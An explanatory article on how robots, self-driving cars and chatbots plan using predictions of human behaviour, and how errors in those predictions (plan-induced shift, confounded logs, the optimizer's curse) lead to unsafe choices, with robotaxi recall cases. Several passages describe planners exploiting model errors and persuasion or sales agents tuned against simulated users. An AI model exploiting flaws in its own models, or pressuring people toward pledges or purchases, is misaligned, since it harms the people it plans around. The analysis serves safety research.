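# Risks of planning with foundation-model predictions of human behaviour

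## How a machine plans with a model of people

Robots, self-driving cars and conversational programs work among people, and the results of their actions depend on how those people respond. Many therefore contain a human model, or predictor, which is a learned model that outputs what a person is likely to do or say next, given the situation and sometimes the machine's own planned action. A second part, the planner, compares possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. For a long time engineers built each human model for a single task, often by hand. More recently they have turned to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, including predicting human behaviour. Most of the risks of this arrangement arise because the planner acts on the predictor's output whether or not it is correct.

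### The planning loop

For example, when a self-driving car has to move into a lane where another car is already driving, its sensors first record both cars' positions and speeds. The planner then lists candidate actions, such as merging now, edging towards the line or dropping back. For each action, it queries the human model, which returns the other driver's likely reactions, such as braking to make room or holding speed, and the probability of each. The planner scores every pairing of action and reaction for progress, comfort and collisions. It then averages each action's scores, weighted by probability, and picks the action with the best average. The car carries out only the first fraction of a second of that plan before the sensors take a new reading and the cycle repeats.

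Schmerling, Leung and colleagues built an early system of this kind in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017). They recorded 1,105 encounters in a driving simulator in which two human drivers had to swap lanes before a highway cutoff, then trained a neural network on the recordings to predict the range of human responses to a given manoeuvre. Their planner looked 1.5 seconds ahead and simulated nearly 100,000 possible futures for the human driver every 0.3 seconds.

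In symbols, let s be the situation, a an action, h the person's reaction, and U(a, h) a number for how good the outcome is. The planner's rule is:

choose the a that maximizes E[U(a, h)], with h drawn from P(h | s, a).

E stands for the expected value, the average of U over all reactions, each weighted by its probability. P(h | s, a) is the human model: the probability it assigns to reaction h in situation s if the machine does a. (Many papers minimize a cost instead, which is the same rule with the sign reversed.)

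The person's real reaction comes from a different distribution, Q(h | s, a). Nobody can write Q down. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) remarks that doing so would take access to the person's brain. The planner therefore uses P instead, which can lead it to choose a bad action. Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful merge is worth 1, a merge that the other driver refuses is worth −20, and waiting is worth 0. If P puts the chance of yielding at 98%, merging has an expected value of 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58, so the planner merges. If drivers in fact yield 90% of the time, merging is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so an error of eight percentage points makes the planner merge when it should wait.

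A robot can tolerate a good deal of error in its model of a person if it replans at every cycle. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes an online experiment in which 234 people solved route puzzles with a robot avatar. The robot's model wrongly assumed that the person would follow the best joint plan. The pair finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed that plan each time the person reached a target than when it kept to its first plan. A car has less opportunity to change its plan once it is halfway into a gap in traffic.

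### Why machines need a model of people

A planner with no human model has to treat people as moving obstacles. Dragan describes cars that never merge onto a highway, or that sit at a four-way stop because another driver could always go. Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. As *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) defines it, once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner finds every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

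In the same study, over 488 runs through real crowds, a planner that did not expect people to make room behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one whose model included cooperation. A simpler planner, which only reacted to whatever was nearby, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. At densities approaching 0.8, the robot with the fullest cooperation model did about as well as a human operator steering by remote control. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) points to threefold losses of performance even in sparser crowds, between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. It treats the vehicle that creeps across an intersection and the robot that joins a stream of pedestrians too fast as examples of the same problem.

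Any machine that moves among people has some assumption about them built in, even if it is only that they will keep doing what they are doing. Designers therefore rarely have the option of a safe machine with no model of people.

### People who ignore the machine and people who react to it

Models of people differ most in whether the machine's own plan enters the prediction. Sripathy and colleagues compare three models of another driver. In the crudest, the driver keeps a constant speed and heading. In the second, the driver has goals but plans as if the robot car will hold its speed. In the third, the driver responds to the robot car's actual plan, and planning with this model takes about four times as long as with the first. In one simulated scene, the gap in the next lane is too small for the robot car, but the driver there will yield if the car gradually angles its nose in. Only the third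 model predicts this, so only a planner that uses it merges because it expects the driver to yield.

In the notation above, the simpler models supply P(h | s), which omits a. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) argues that no gain in forecasting accuracy can make up for this omission, because a forecast that does not depend on the plan amounts to assuming that nobody will react to it. The evidence comes from closed-loop tests, in which simulated or real people react to what the machine does. A plan can also be compared with a fixed recording, but the other drivers in the recording respond to the car that was originally there. In the closed-loop tests, replacing reaction-aware predictions with forecasts that ignored the car's plan lowered the score by 4.36 points out of 100 on 30 lane-change scenes. On a benchmark of difficult but less interactive traffic, the same change made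 almost no difference (a gain of 0.14). Where people would do much the same whatever the machine did, the simpler forecast is enough, and it can go wrong in fewer ways.

A planner that predicts how people will react to its actions can expect them to give way more readily than they do. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compares several planners that use the same learned predictor in simulated traffic. The planner that forecast first and planned afterwards completed 37.5% of its merges into an adjacent lane, against 75% for the paper's own planner, which queried the model for reactions to a range of candidate plans. On a highway on-ramp, however, three simpler planners that also took the car's plan into account collided in 15 to 25% of 20 runs, compared with 10% for the forecast-first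 planner, because their predictions overestimated how readily the approaching car would yield. The paper's full planner, which weighed several possible reactions and updated their probabilities as it drove, had no collisions. The samples are small, and the other drivers were programs with varying degrees of cooperativeness, but it is plausible that assuming people will adapt to the machine's plan makes a bold plan look safer than it is.

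### Querying the model in the moment, or training against it beforehand

All the planners above query the human model while choosing an action. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this decision-time planning and contrasts it with background planning, in which an agent uses a model to improve itself when the agent is not interacting with the real environment.

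Background planning usually means reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent tries actions, is rewarded for their outcomes, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps a situation directly to an action. RL needs far more practice than real people will sit through, so developers use simulated people. For agents that talk, developers train or test with a user simulator, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation.

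Behaviour cloning trains a model to copy recorded human actions, without using a reward. The trained model can serve as a model of people or as the machine's own policy, and either way it inherits the gaps in the data. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that driving data consist mostly of cars keeping to their lane. Planners trained on such data have proposed worse manoeuvres in interactive scenes than a simple lane-following rule.

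Conversational systems use both arrangements. In the negotiation system of *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model receives a list of candidate messages, writes out how the rest of the negotiation would go after each one, including the opponent's lines, and scores each candidate. This is a decision-time query, with the opponent's replies in place of the other driver's braking. In *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot that asks for charity donations rehearses the conversation with a simulated donor, who has a personality profile, before it picks a strategy. One version obtained a pledge in every test conversation, though the donors in the test were also simulated. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) instead trains its persuader in advance against users simulated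 by a language model, but warns that such users bring bias, drift in behaviour and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

Neither arrangement is better in every case. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two without focusing on models of people. They found that modern decision-time methods can match or beat background ones when the agent has to learn its model or move to a new task. For the risks discussed here, it matters more whether an error can be traced to a particular prediction. With decision-time queries, an engineer can log the prediction behind each action and compare it with what the person then did. Schmerling and colleagues kept prediction separate from the choice of action partly for this transparency. In background planning, the predictor's mistakes become part of the policy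 during training, and the finished agent may never query the human model again, so there is no single prediction to check.

### What a foundation model adds and what it hides

Hand-built models of people are narrow, but their assumptions are easy to inspect and dispute. Dragan's model of a driver assumes that the person takes the robot's plan as given and does whatever best serves their own goals. Her model of someone taking a mug from a robot assumes that the person chooses the most comfortable grip at that instant, even if they must then twist their arm to put the mug down. Neither model covers a pedestrian who waves the car on, or a customer who wants to talk to her husband before deciding.

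Foundation models are trained on a vast amount of text about how people behave, they handle language directly, and they can give a prediction, though not always a reliable one, for situations that no engineer anticipated. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) tested language models on three social datasets without training them for the task, and they performed about as well as purpose-built models. In preliminary results from a follow-up experiment with 65 participants, a robot that passed utensils did better when it planned with such a model than when it considered only the next step. However, the models' predictions shifted with the wording of the prompt, and they made mistakes in spatial and numerical reasoning.

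Such a query requires little. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives the model a description of a household morning, a list of what the person intends to do next, and a statement that the robot has just moved the laptop to the sofa. It then asks what the person would do about it, with a one-sentence reason. Changing a few words adapts the prompt from laptops to raw steak. One line of the prompt keeps part of the old explicit assumption by instructing the model that this person moves objects in ways that minimize their own effort. Everything else about the simulated person is encoded in the model's internal numbers, where no one can inspect it as a list of assumptions.

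Driving predictors are foundation models only in a looser sense. SMART, which both Distelzweig's and Mustafa's groups use, generates movement piece by piece as a language model generates words, but it is trained only on traffic data. Learned driving models can be opaque too. *INTERACT* (2026), a separate paper from Distelzweig's of the same title, observes that many of them encode the whole scene in one internal state, which makes it hard to isolate how the car's own behaviour affects everyone else.

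A foundation model almost always returns a confident answer, even when it has little evidence. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had language models predict whether particular readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given their earlier reactions. The larger of two open models was right 53.6% of the time, while predictions from a tally of each reader's past likes were right 59% of the time. The model's average confidence was 72% when it was wrong and 75% when it was right, so a planner could have learned very little from its confidence about which predictions to trust. Further training on this one task raised accuracy to 75.8% and brought confidence almost exactly into line with accuracy, so planners who have data on the people in question may be able to get more reliable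 predictions. Planners without such data have more reason to distrust the model's confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that language models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks.

### How the predictions fail

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which it is used. A predictor trained on how people drive on dry roads may be inaccurate about how they drive on ice, regardless of what the machine does.

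Plan-induced shift is distribution shift that the machine causes by its choice of plan, because people react to what the machine does. If the training data contain only cars that merge politely, a planner that chooses to force its way in creates a situation for which the predictor has no examples.

Predictor exploitation means choosing an action because the human model wrongly predicts a good reaction to it. This can happen without intent, because such actions score well and a search through many candidates finds them. The planner of Distelzweig and colleagues predicts reactions once for each broad manoeuvre, then refines the exact path without updating the prediction, with a penalty for straying far from the original manoeuvre. When they removed the penalty, the car's progress score rose by 4.0 points on the harder benchmark, but its score for keeping a safe time margin before a possible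 collision fell by 6.3 points.

A human model is homogenized if the people it predicts differ from one another less than real people do. The term also covers a model that developers reuse so widely that its errors recur everywhere. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives a small example: GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. The same narrowness can affect a digital twin, a language model given data about one real person so it can answer or act as that person would.

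The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how an agent does with simulated people and how it does with real ones. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, examined it using 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a user simulator the opening part of a real conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that with the real one. The two matched closely for people who went on to buy. Those who never bought showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time and real ones 45%, so an agent that practised on the simulator would learn to pitch more than it should. Chen also tried telling the simulator that it was free to lose interest. This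 made the simulated customers more reluctant on average, but much of the added reluctance appeared in simulations of people who had bought.

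## A lane merge: how planning picks out the predictor's errors

A merge in front of another car succeeds only if the driver behind makes room, so its value depends heavily on one prediction. This makes it convenient for tracing how a planner comes to rely on its predictor's mistakes. All the driving planners below query the human model when they decide what to do.

### A plan that counts on the other driver braking

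Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, wanted to make self-driving cars less timid. Cars that only keep out of other drivers' way are also hard for people to interpret, so the team gave their car a model of a driver who reacts to it. The modelled driver takes the actions that score highest on a reward function, given what the robot car is about to do. This function is a numerical score that favours progress and penalizes closeness to other cars or to the edge of the road. The team set the weights in the score using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that best explains recorded driving.

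If h*(a) is the driver's best response to the car's plan a, the planner's rule becomes:

choose the a that maximizes U(a, h*(a)).

This is the general planning rule with one certain reaction in place of a range of reactions and their probabilities.

When the team rewarded the car for slowing the other driver, or just for reaching its own goal faster, the planner chose to merge in front of the human car because the model predicted that the driver would brake. Nobody had programmed the car to cut in. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues contrasts this planner with one that treats the human car as a moving obstacle and merges behind it. Planning with the driver model also led the car to back up slightly at a four-way stop to get the other driver to go first.

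Ten licensed drivers met the car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove significantly slower when the car planned to slow them, but their speeds did not match those the model predicted. Predicting the direction of a driver's reaction is enough if the goal is only to slow the driver down, but a safe merge also depends on how soon and how hard the driver brakes.

Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, measured how large an error it takes to turn such a plan into a crash. They held the car's plan fixed and searched for the human actions that would be worst for the car. They considered only actions that a driver might choose if the driver's true reward function never differed from the learned one by more than δ, which are the actions whose learned score lies within 2δ of the best score. In a simulated lane change, the car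 was safe when the driver followed the model exactly, but a collision became possible once δ reached 0.11. For crossing an intersection, the threshold was only 0.025.

To estimate what deviation to expect, they asked a person to choose between pairs of trajectories 100 times, and settled on δ = 0.1 at a stated confidence level of 0.74. With that estimate, the lane change narrowly passes and the intersection crossing fails. The units mean little outside this model, but the actions that caused the crash scored almost as well as the predicted ones, so the other driver did not have to do anything bizarre to cause it.

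### Theory of mind against a black box

Sadigh's driver model is a theory-of-mind model, which assumes that the driver wants certain things and acts to get them, and learns only how much each one matters to the driver. The alternative is a black-box model, a neural network that learns to predict the driver's next moves directly from the situation and the car's plan. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared the two on a merge in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*. All the human drivers were simulated, so the team could control exactly how wrong each model's assumptions were.

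The robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with two trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes. A human-driven car follows in either the middle or the left lane. The robot car gets the most reward by moving left in front of the human-driven car, which must then make space. The more cautious plan is to let that car pass and merge behind it.

In the first test, the simulated driver fitted the theory-of-mind assumptions perfectly. Both models began with recordings of a driver alone on the road. The car with the theory-of-mind model merged in front of the human from the start, because its model predicted that a driver who wants to avoid collisions will make room, even though no recording showed this. The black-box network had learned from solitary driving that the human's moves do not depend on other cars, so its planner waited. It still waited after training on recordings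 of the robot driving at constant speed near the human. Letting the robot collect its own data did not help either, because it never attempted the merge and so never recorded anyone making room. The black box caught up only when the researchers supplied data from ideal merges, and it needed roughly ten times as much data.

The black-box failure is a case of plan-induced shift. Swamy and colleagues cite a result showing that a predictor with error rate ε on its test data can build up errors of the order of εT² when a planner relies on it for T steps, so doubling the number of steps can quadruple the error. This can happen because each mistake can take the car into situations that the training data cover less well, where further mistakes are more likely.

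The team then altered the simulated driver in eight ways that broke the theory-of-mind model's assumptions. One driver had blind spots, another looked only one step ahead, and another panicked and stopped when a car came close behind. The most aggressive driver was designed to stay in front of the robot car. To create it, the researchers turned the penalty for being near the robot into a reward centred just ahead of the robot.

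The theory-of-mind model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than the driver really did. Because of this false prediction, the planner merged in front, and over the whole run it earned more reward than the planner with the black-box model, whose results did not improve with more data. Merging in front of this driver was the better choice over the full run, at least by the reward function the researchers had written, but the worse choice over the short stretch the planner considered. The false prediction made merging look better over that stretch, which cancelled out the error caused by not planning further ahead.

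This was predictor exploitation, though by luck the result was good. Swamy and colleagues warn that in another environment the same wrong assumptions might combine badly with a short-sighted planner. On a real road, where wrong predictions have contributed to crashes and recalls, few people would want a car to merge because it wrongly expects another driver to brake. An earlier version of their experiment went wrong because almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan. The robot approached from behind and tried to get the human to move out of its lane, and in most wrong predictions the human moved over anyway. A prediction error matters to a planner only if it changes which plan the planner chooses, and average accuracy over a set of recordings does not measure that.

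### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

There is a general reason not to expect the luck that Swamy's robot had. Suppose plan i has true value V(i) and the planner estimates it as V(i) + e(i), where each error e(i) averages zero, so each estimate is unbiased on its own. A plan can still rank first either because it is good or because its error is large and positive, so the errors of top-ranked plans average above zero.

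The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best plan, so on average it is at least as high as that plan's true value. No available plan is worth more than the best one. The chosen plan's estimate is therefore too high on average, or at best exactly right, a result known as the optimizer's curse.

Its size is easiest to see when all plans are truly worth 0 and the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best estimate is then simply the largest of n draws. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all n do is Φ(x)ⁿ. The average of the largest draw is:

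E[max] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The answer is about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A planner that searches 1,000 worthless plans expects a gain of 3.2 and gets nothing. A more thorough search makes the disappointment larger, though each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

The problem is worse in practice because the predictor's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose that 90 of 100 worthless plans are ordinary manoeuvres whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the other 10 are unusual manoeuvres whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 because the training data contain few examples of them. The best-looking ordinary plan will seem to be worth about 0.5, and the best-looking unusual plan about 1.5. More than 95% of the time, the planner will choose one of the 10 unusual plans,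 about which the predictor has the least evidence.

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) observed this pattern in simulated machines. They trained neural networks to predict the physics of five tasks, used a planner to choose actions with those networks, and compared the predicted reward with the actual reward. The predicted reward was often too high with the learned networks, but rarely when the planner used the exact simulator instead. For a humanoid body, the planner found a sequence of actions that the network predicted would leave the body floating in mid-air.

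In another task, catching a ball in a cup, the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The networks predicted collisions between ball and cup when given recorded sequences of actions, but the planner's search found a sequence for which they failed to. The equivalent in traffic would be an odd speed or angle of approach for which the predictor wrongly predicts that every driver will brake. Lutter and colleagues also found that lower prediction error did not reliably mean better planning. When they trained the networks to predict further and further ahead, the error kept falling, but the reward eventually fell too.

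These experiments involve no people, and the figures of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 assume that every plan has its own independent error. A car's candidate plans are often nearly identical, so their errors are similar. This shrinks the optimizer's curse, because the planner has fewer independent chances to pick a plan that an error makes look too good. But shared errors can make every merge look better than it is.

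### Merges that people chose to make

Recorded human driving contains such a shared error, because people choose when to merge. Suppose a log contains 1,000 gaps in traffic, and the driver behind is willing to yield in 600 of them and unwilling in 400. People who want to merge can often tell whether that driver will yield from a glance, a wave or a slight change of speed that the sensors miss, and they decide whether to merge accordingly.

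| Driver behind | Gaps | People merged | People waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Unyielding | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| All | 1,000 | 580 | 420 |

Drivers yielded in 540 of the 580 merges, or 93%. A predictor trained on this log will therefore estimate a 93% chance of yielding if the car merges. If a successful merge is worth +10 and a failed one −50, the planner calculates an expected value of (540 × 10 − 40 × 50) / 580, or about +5.9, and merges. Because it lacks the cues that people used, it merges at every gap and meets yielding drivers at their overall rate of 60%. The true expected value of its plan is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14.

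The 93% figure correctly describes the merges that people made. The drivers in the log benefited from being selective, scoring an average of +3.4 per gap. But the other driver's willingness to yield was a confounder, meaning that it affected both whether people merged and how the merge turned out. A log of a million gaps would give the same 93%, and a test on fresh recordings of human merges would confirm it. In the notation of causal inference, P(yield | merge) is 0.93 and P(yield | do(merge)) is 0.60, where "do" marks an action imposed regardless of the circumstances.

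In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) identified a closely related flaw in the predictors that many interactive planners use. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes the standard approach, in which the network receives a planned path for the robot car and predicts what the other drivers will do. During training, the network is given the path that a recorded car actually took, but that car was itself responding to the other drivers. If it accelerated all the way through a junction, the other driver had probably already begun to give way, so the network learns to use the end of the path as evidence of what happened at the beginning. When a planner later submits its own path, the network predicts how the other drivers would behave if they had, in effect, known the plan in advance.

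Tang and colleagues demonstrated this with two simulated cars heading for the same point, each 15 metres away. The human car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human car would normally go first. The robot car then accelerates hard to 10 metres per second and reaches the point after 1.75 seconds. The human car would reach it after about 1.9 seconds if it did not slow down. Using 10,000 simulated trials, the team compared the conditional prediction with what happened when the robot car carried out its plan. According to the conditional prediction, the human always yields and the cars never collide. In the simulated outcomes, the human sometimes did not yield, and when they did, they began to brake much later than predicted.

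Sadigh's 2016 model has a similar weakness by design, because it assumes that the driver knows the car's plan. The team justified this by keeping the plan so short that the driver could roughly guess the rest of it. That assumption is reasonable when the car is already drifting across the line, but less so when it is about to cut in suddenly.

Predictors with this flaw score better on the usual tests. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) cites a 10% gain in accuracy for a conditional model, which receives the car's future path, over one that does not. Part of such a gain may come from predicting people's reactions better, and part from clues that will be absent when the car chooses its own path. Tang and colleagues argue that on recorded data a conditional model will always beat one that predicts the effect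 of an imposed plan, because nobody imposed any plans in the recordings. They propose first checking whether the later part of the robot car's path influences the prediction for earlier moments. It should have almost no influence, since people cannot react to what has not happened yet. Trajectron++, a leading predictor at the time, failed this check on real traffic data.

More recent predictors can pass it by design. The *INTERACT* planner of Distelzweig and colleagues uses a network that predicts everyone's next short movement from what everyone has done so far. To predict a merge, the planner replaces the robot car's predicted movement with the planned one after each step. The predicted drivers therefore react only to what the car has already done, not to what it plans to do later. This does not fix the error in the example of the 1,000 gaps. If the drivers in the recordings moved over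 only after a wave that the sensors did not record, a step-by-step network will still learn that people generally brake for a car that starts to move over.

### Limits on plans, ensembles and pessimism

The simplest remedy is to let the planner choose from fewer plans. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the term planner overfitting for behaviour that a planner has tuned to the errors of its model, by analogy with a statistical model tuned to the noise in its data. They prove a bound on what a planner loses by relying on an imperfect model while choosing from a restricted set of plans:

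loss ≤ [V(best plan) − V(best allowed plan)] + 2 × max |V(p) − V̂(p)|,

where V is a plan's true value, V̂ is its value according to the model, and the maximum runs over all allowed plans p. The first term is the price of the restriction, and it grows as the designer forbids more plans. The second is the worst error that the planner can still run into, and it shrinks.

In their experiments, which did not involve people, Arumugam and colleagues generated small random decision problems and learned a model of each from between 5 and 50 short samples of experience. Planners that looked a moderate distance ahead did better in the real problem than those that looked very far ahead or hardly at all, and the best distance increased with more data. Making the planner allow for some random actions had almost the same effect, and again a moderate amount worked best. The effect was similar because a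 plan that has to work despite random slips cannot depend on a precise error in the model.

*INTERACT* penalises plans for straying from the original manoeuvre, a limit that suits driving. Distelzweig and colleagues assume that people react mainly to the intention a path expresses, so a predicted reaction should still apply as long as the adjusted path stays close to the original. Negotiation programs use a related limit, keeping their plans close to human play. Such a limit keeps the planner near the manoeuvre for which it has a prediction, but does not make that prediction more accurate. In the example of the 1,000 gaps, the merge that loses 14 points is the ordinary, well-documented one.

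The system in *Driving is a Game* (2025) alternates between choosing a plan and updating its predictions of what other vehicles will do, and it limits the updates using an estimate of its own confidence. Limiting them made driving safer and more stable in lane changes, where small prediction errors can quickly lead to unsafe manoeuvres. The paper also found that forecasting each vehicle separately gave better results on every benchmark than a more elaborate joint forecast. The paper's explanation is that a joint forecast commits every vehicle to one version of the encounter before the car has chosen what to do.

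An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting points. Averaging their predictions cancels out errors that differ from one network to the next. If the errors of five networks were fully independent, the overestimate for the best of 100 worthless plans would fall from 2.5 to about 1.1 (2.5 divided by the square root of 5). Lutter and colleagues found that, for one type of network, an ensemble doubled the reward in the ball-and-cup task and raised it by up to 20% in other tasks, with little gain beyond five networks. Planning with an ensemble still produced the floating humanoid, and Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation.

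Designers can also use a pessimistic planner, which lowers the score of any plan on which the networks in an ensemble disagree, since disagreement usually means that the training data contain few similar cases. In the earlier example of 90 ordinary and 10 unusual plans, subtracting 1.5 times the typical error would lower the best unusual plan's score to about 0 and the best ordinary plan's to about 0.2, so the planner would usually choose an ordinary plan.

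This is probably the best general defence against plans that exploit gaps in the data, but it does not work against a confounded log. Five networks trained on the same 580 merges would all learn that drivers yield 93% of the time, and their agreement would make the merge look especially safe.

### The price of caution

A designer who suspects a hidden bias can penalize all merges, familiar or not. In the example, a penalty of 6 points outweighs the predicted +5.9, so the car waits at every gap. It earns 0 per gap, which is better than −14 but worse than the +3.4 that people earned, and it waits even for the 600 drivers who would have let it in. Taken far enough, this caution produces the freezing robot, which can find no way forward that looks safe. Planning for the worst thing a person might do has the same drawback, and Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia call such models potentially "extremely conservative".

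A frozen car also stops collecting evidence that could correct its predictor. The black-box planner in Swamy and colleagues' experiment never merged in front of anyone, so its own experience never contradicted its prediction that people do not make room. A penalty on merging would have the same effect. Overconfident planners do encounter evidence of their errors, but they endanger people in the next lane in the process.

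Engineers have long faced this trade-off on the standard tests. nuPlan is a benchmark built from recorded traffic. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, among planners that account for other vehicles' future movements, the strongest on nuPlan have assumed that those vehicles hold their speed. Planners that predicted how other vehicles would react had richer models but had not driven better. *INTERACT* overtook the older planners in 2026, with its largest gains in interactive scenes. This is good evidence that a car can be less timid without driving worse in simulation. However, the other drivers in those tests are programs, so the tests cannot measure how often real people fail to yield.

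A car can avoid some of the trade-off by finding out what kind of driver it is dealing with. The poster by Sadigh and colleagues includes a version of their planner that receives an extra reward for actions that reveal the other driver's style. Such a car can nudge towards the next lane, watch the response, and then complete the merge or drop back. If a nudge identified every yielding driver in the example and had no drawbacks, merging would be worth +6 per gap, more than people achieved. A real nudge will be less informative and will sometimes annoy or alarm the other driver. It also helps only if the car recognizes an unyielding driver while it still has room to drop back, so the car needs to leave a margin for error in its prediction.

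## Robotaxi recalls and wrong predictions, 2022 to 2026

In most of the experiments above, the other drivers were programs. Robotaxis, most of which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, have to plan around real people. Some of their failures are public because US law requires a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before filing. In four recalls between 2022 and 2025, the companies traced the problem at least partly to a wrong prediction of what another vehicle would do. A fifth, from 2026, concerns lane changes that could have had the same cause. All five involve software that chose its actions while the car was driving, so any predictions it used were decision-time queries.

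### A left turn across traffic

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, began an unprotected left turn (one without a green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic). Another car was approaching at about 40 mph, in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. An emergency component called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the Cruise car stopped partway through its turn. The other car then left the turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

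The lane was good evidence for a right turn, and the police found the other driver most at fault. But drivers usually slow down before they turn, so the car's speed was evidence against one. Cruise did not report how its predictor weighed lane and speed, or what probability it gave to the turn.

Braking may have been a reasonable choice even if that probability was low. Suppose, as an invented example, that a front-end collision is five times as bad as a rear collision, and that the car can only brake or carry on. Braking leads to the rear collision if the other car goes straight, and carrying on leads to the front-end collision if it turns. If p is the probability of a turn, braking is better whenever 5p > 1 − p, or p is above one in six. A planner could therefore brake for a turn it had rated as unlikely. Cruise similarly described the decision as a choice between two risks, and said the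 system took the one less likely to end in a serious crash. But the planner had a better option, since Cruise also found that its updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the collision.

Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With only one event, the true rate could be as high as about one in 22,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. The larger problem is that very few of those turns can have involved a speeding car in a turn lane, so the figure does not measure how well the predictor handled that situation. If only ten turns involved one, the predictor failed in one case out of ten.

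After the crash, Cruise stopped its whole fleet from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where the cars drove. On 6 July it installed an update that improved prediction in similar conditions, then gradually reintroduced the turns. The recall covered 80 vehicles. It is unclear whether the other driver had always intended to go straight or did so because the Cruise car had stopped in the way. If the stopped car was the reason, its braking helped make the prediction wrong, which would be plan-induced shift.

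### A bus with a hidden front and a truck towed backwards

Cruise's next prediction failure involved a bus that was behaving normally. On 23 March 2023, an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out from a stop in front of a Cruise car. As Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains, the car at first detected both sections, but the rear one then blocked its view of the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software still estimated that the hidden front section was moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. The planner therefore braked too late, and the car hit the bus at about 10 mph. The crash damaged the car's front fender but injured nobody.

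Cruise called the bus's movements "reasonable and predictable" in its blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Its cars met such buses every day and had driven over a million miles without a driver, but this was their only collision of the kind. The faulty element had been in the software only since 12 January, and the failure depended on the positions of the vehicles, the car's speed and a slowdown within a few seconds of the front section disappearing. Cruise's simulations indicated that a collision was extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. The company updated all 300 affected cars within two days.

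The rear section was visibly slowing in front of the car, and this information could have corrected the prediction. Software that compares each prediction with what happens next could in principle have raised an alarm. The statistical monitors used for robots among pedestrians are based on the same idea.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had a similar problem in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one.

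Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the defect to an incorrect prediction of how the towed vehicle would move, but does not give the predicted path. Presumably the software predicted that the pickup would fall into line behind the tow truck and clear the lane, which would not have required the planner to slow down or move over. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January but did not say what the update changed.

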